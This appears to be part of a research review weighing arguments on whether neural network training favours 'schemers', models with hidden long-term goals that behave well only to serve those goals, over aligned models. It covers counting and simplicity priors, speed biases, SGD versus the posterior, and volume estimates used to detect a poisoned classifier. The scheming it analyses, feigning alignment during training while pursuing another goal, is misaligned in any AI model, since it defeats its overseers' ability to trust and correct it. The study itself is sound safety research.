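A simple example with bits illustrates the argument that weight space contains more schemers than aligned models. Suppose a model has 100 bits for describing its goal, and any bits the description doesn't need can take any value. If the intended goal fixes 60 bits and "some long-term goal" fixes only 20, then 2⁴⁰ settings of the bits give an aligned model and 2⁸⁰ give a schemer, about a trillion times as many. The counting argument and the simplicity argument are then equivalent, because a goal with a shorter description leaves more bits free.

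Hubinger reaches this conclusion by assuming that all the models have the same world knowledge and planning ability, so that only their goals differ in complexity. But a schemer must know what its developers want, so under this assumption an aligned model has that knowledge too, and its goal could be a pointer to it instead of a second copy. If the pointer took 25 bits in the example, schemers would outnumber aligned models by 32 to 1 instead of a trillion to 1. Hubinger expects a reliable pointer to take many bits, and the size of the schemers' advantage depends largely on whether he is right.

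Belrose and Pope reject the assumption that a network contains a separate goal. They argue that maintaining planning machinery that could serve any goal is inefficient, and that training usually produces habits suited to particular situations. If so, a "goal" may be only our summary of the network's behavior, and the weights may contain no goal component whose length we could compare.

Even an explicit internal objective might not produce coherent scheming. In one thought experiment, a hospital system generates many possible plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would probably select an odd one that exploits the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than a plan to blackmail the administrators.

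They also parody the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could give the same answer to every new addition problem, which seems simpler than adding. This parody is less convincing than the one about counting, because the network would still have to treat the 992 training problems as exceptions. Recording which of the 100 million problems they are takes about 18,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition needs. A capable schemer doesn't need such a list, because it can work out the right behavior for each training example.

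Belrose and Pope also offer some evidence against scheming. Networks tend to favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Teney and colleagues' measurements support this description for ReLU networks with random weights, but training made those networks much more complex when the data required it. An abrupt change in the input could also correspond to a gradual change in a network's internal features. Belrose and Pope's estimate that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less therefore goes well beyond this evidence.

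Hubinger identifies a different bias that would favor aligned models, a preference for fast computation. A schemer needs extra steps to work out that behaving well serves its goal. He doubts that this preference would help much, because in a translation experiment, the smallest networks that fitted the training data had the worst test loss. But a network with few weights does not necessarily compute quickly. Such a network also has less room for a long description, so the experiment could also count against a preference for short descriptions.

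### Which premise each argument needs

| Argument | What has to be true | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counting of functions | All functions that fit are about equally likely | False for the networks that researchers have measured |
| Counting weight settings | SGD roughly follows the posterior, and schemers have more posterior probability | SGD and the posterior agree roughly on some small tasks; nobody has measured the share of schemers |
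| Simplicity | Training favors simple functions, and schemers are simpler | Many small networks favor simple functions; nobody has compared schemers with aligned models |
| Route through training | Early learning affects the result, and the change to a schemer brings the fastest improvement | Starting points and optimizers can affect the result; nobody has compared the routes |

The simplicity argument does not require SGD to follow the posterior. The optimizer could itself favor simple functions, as gradient descent does when it learns a matrix by starting at low rank and gradually increasing the rank. Evidence that SGD departs from the posterior therefore weakens the argument from weight settings but does not refute the argument from simplicity.

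How far SGD departs from the posterior also matters. Hubinger suggests measuring training's preference for schemers in bits, where a preference of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. In Mingard and colleagues' closest match, the probabilities of individual functions under SGD and the posterior typically differed by less than a factor of ten, or about 3 bits. A distortion of that size could noticeably reduce a 10-bit preference but would hardly affect one of 10,000 bits. However, these experiments mostly concern small classifiers and none measures goals, so the figure is not an estimate for a large model's behavior.

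### Volume estimates and the choice of optimizer

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose distinguished a poisoned image classifier from a normal one by its smaller local volume, even when they used only training data on which the two behaved alike. They hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but they did not test a model with a hidden goal.

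The result for the poisoned classifier also does not show that a schemer would have a small volume. Poisoning probably made the classifier's function more complex, whereas schemers, according to the counting argument, have more total volume because their goals can be simpler. Measurements of local volume alone cannot test that claim about total volume.

Scherlis and Belrose also suggest that adaptive optimizers such as Adam partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions. They treat these optimizers as approximations to natural gradient descent. If they are right, arguments based on the architecture's prior apply less well to models trained with Adam, whether those arguments favor schemers or aligned models. Kerekes and colleagues found that natural gradient descent lost the useful bias in matrix completion, which fits this suggestion. The evidence about Adam itself is weaker,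 since careful tuning removed much of its reported disadvantage against SGD.
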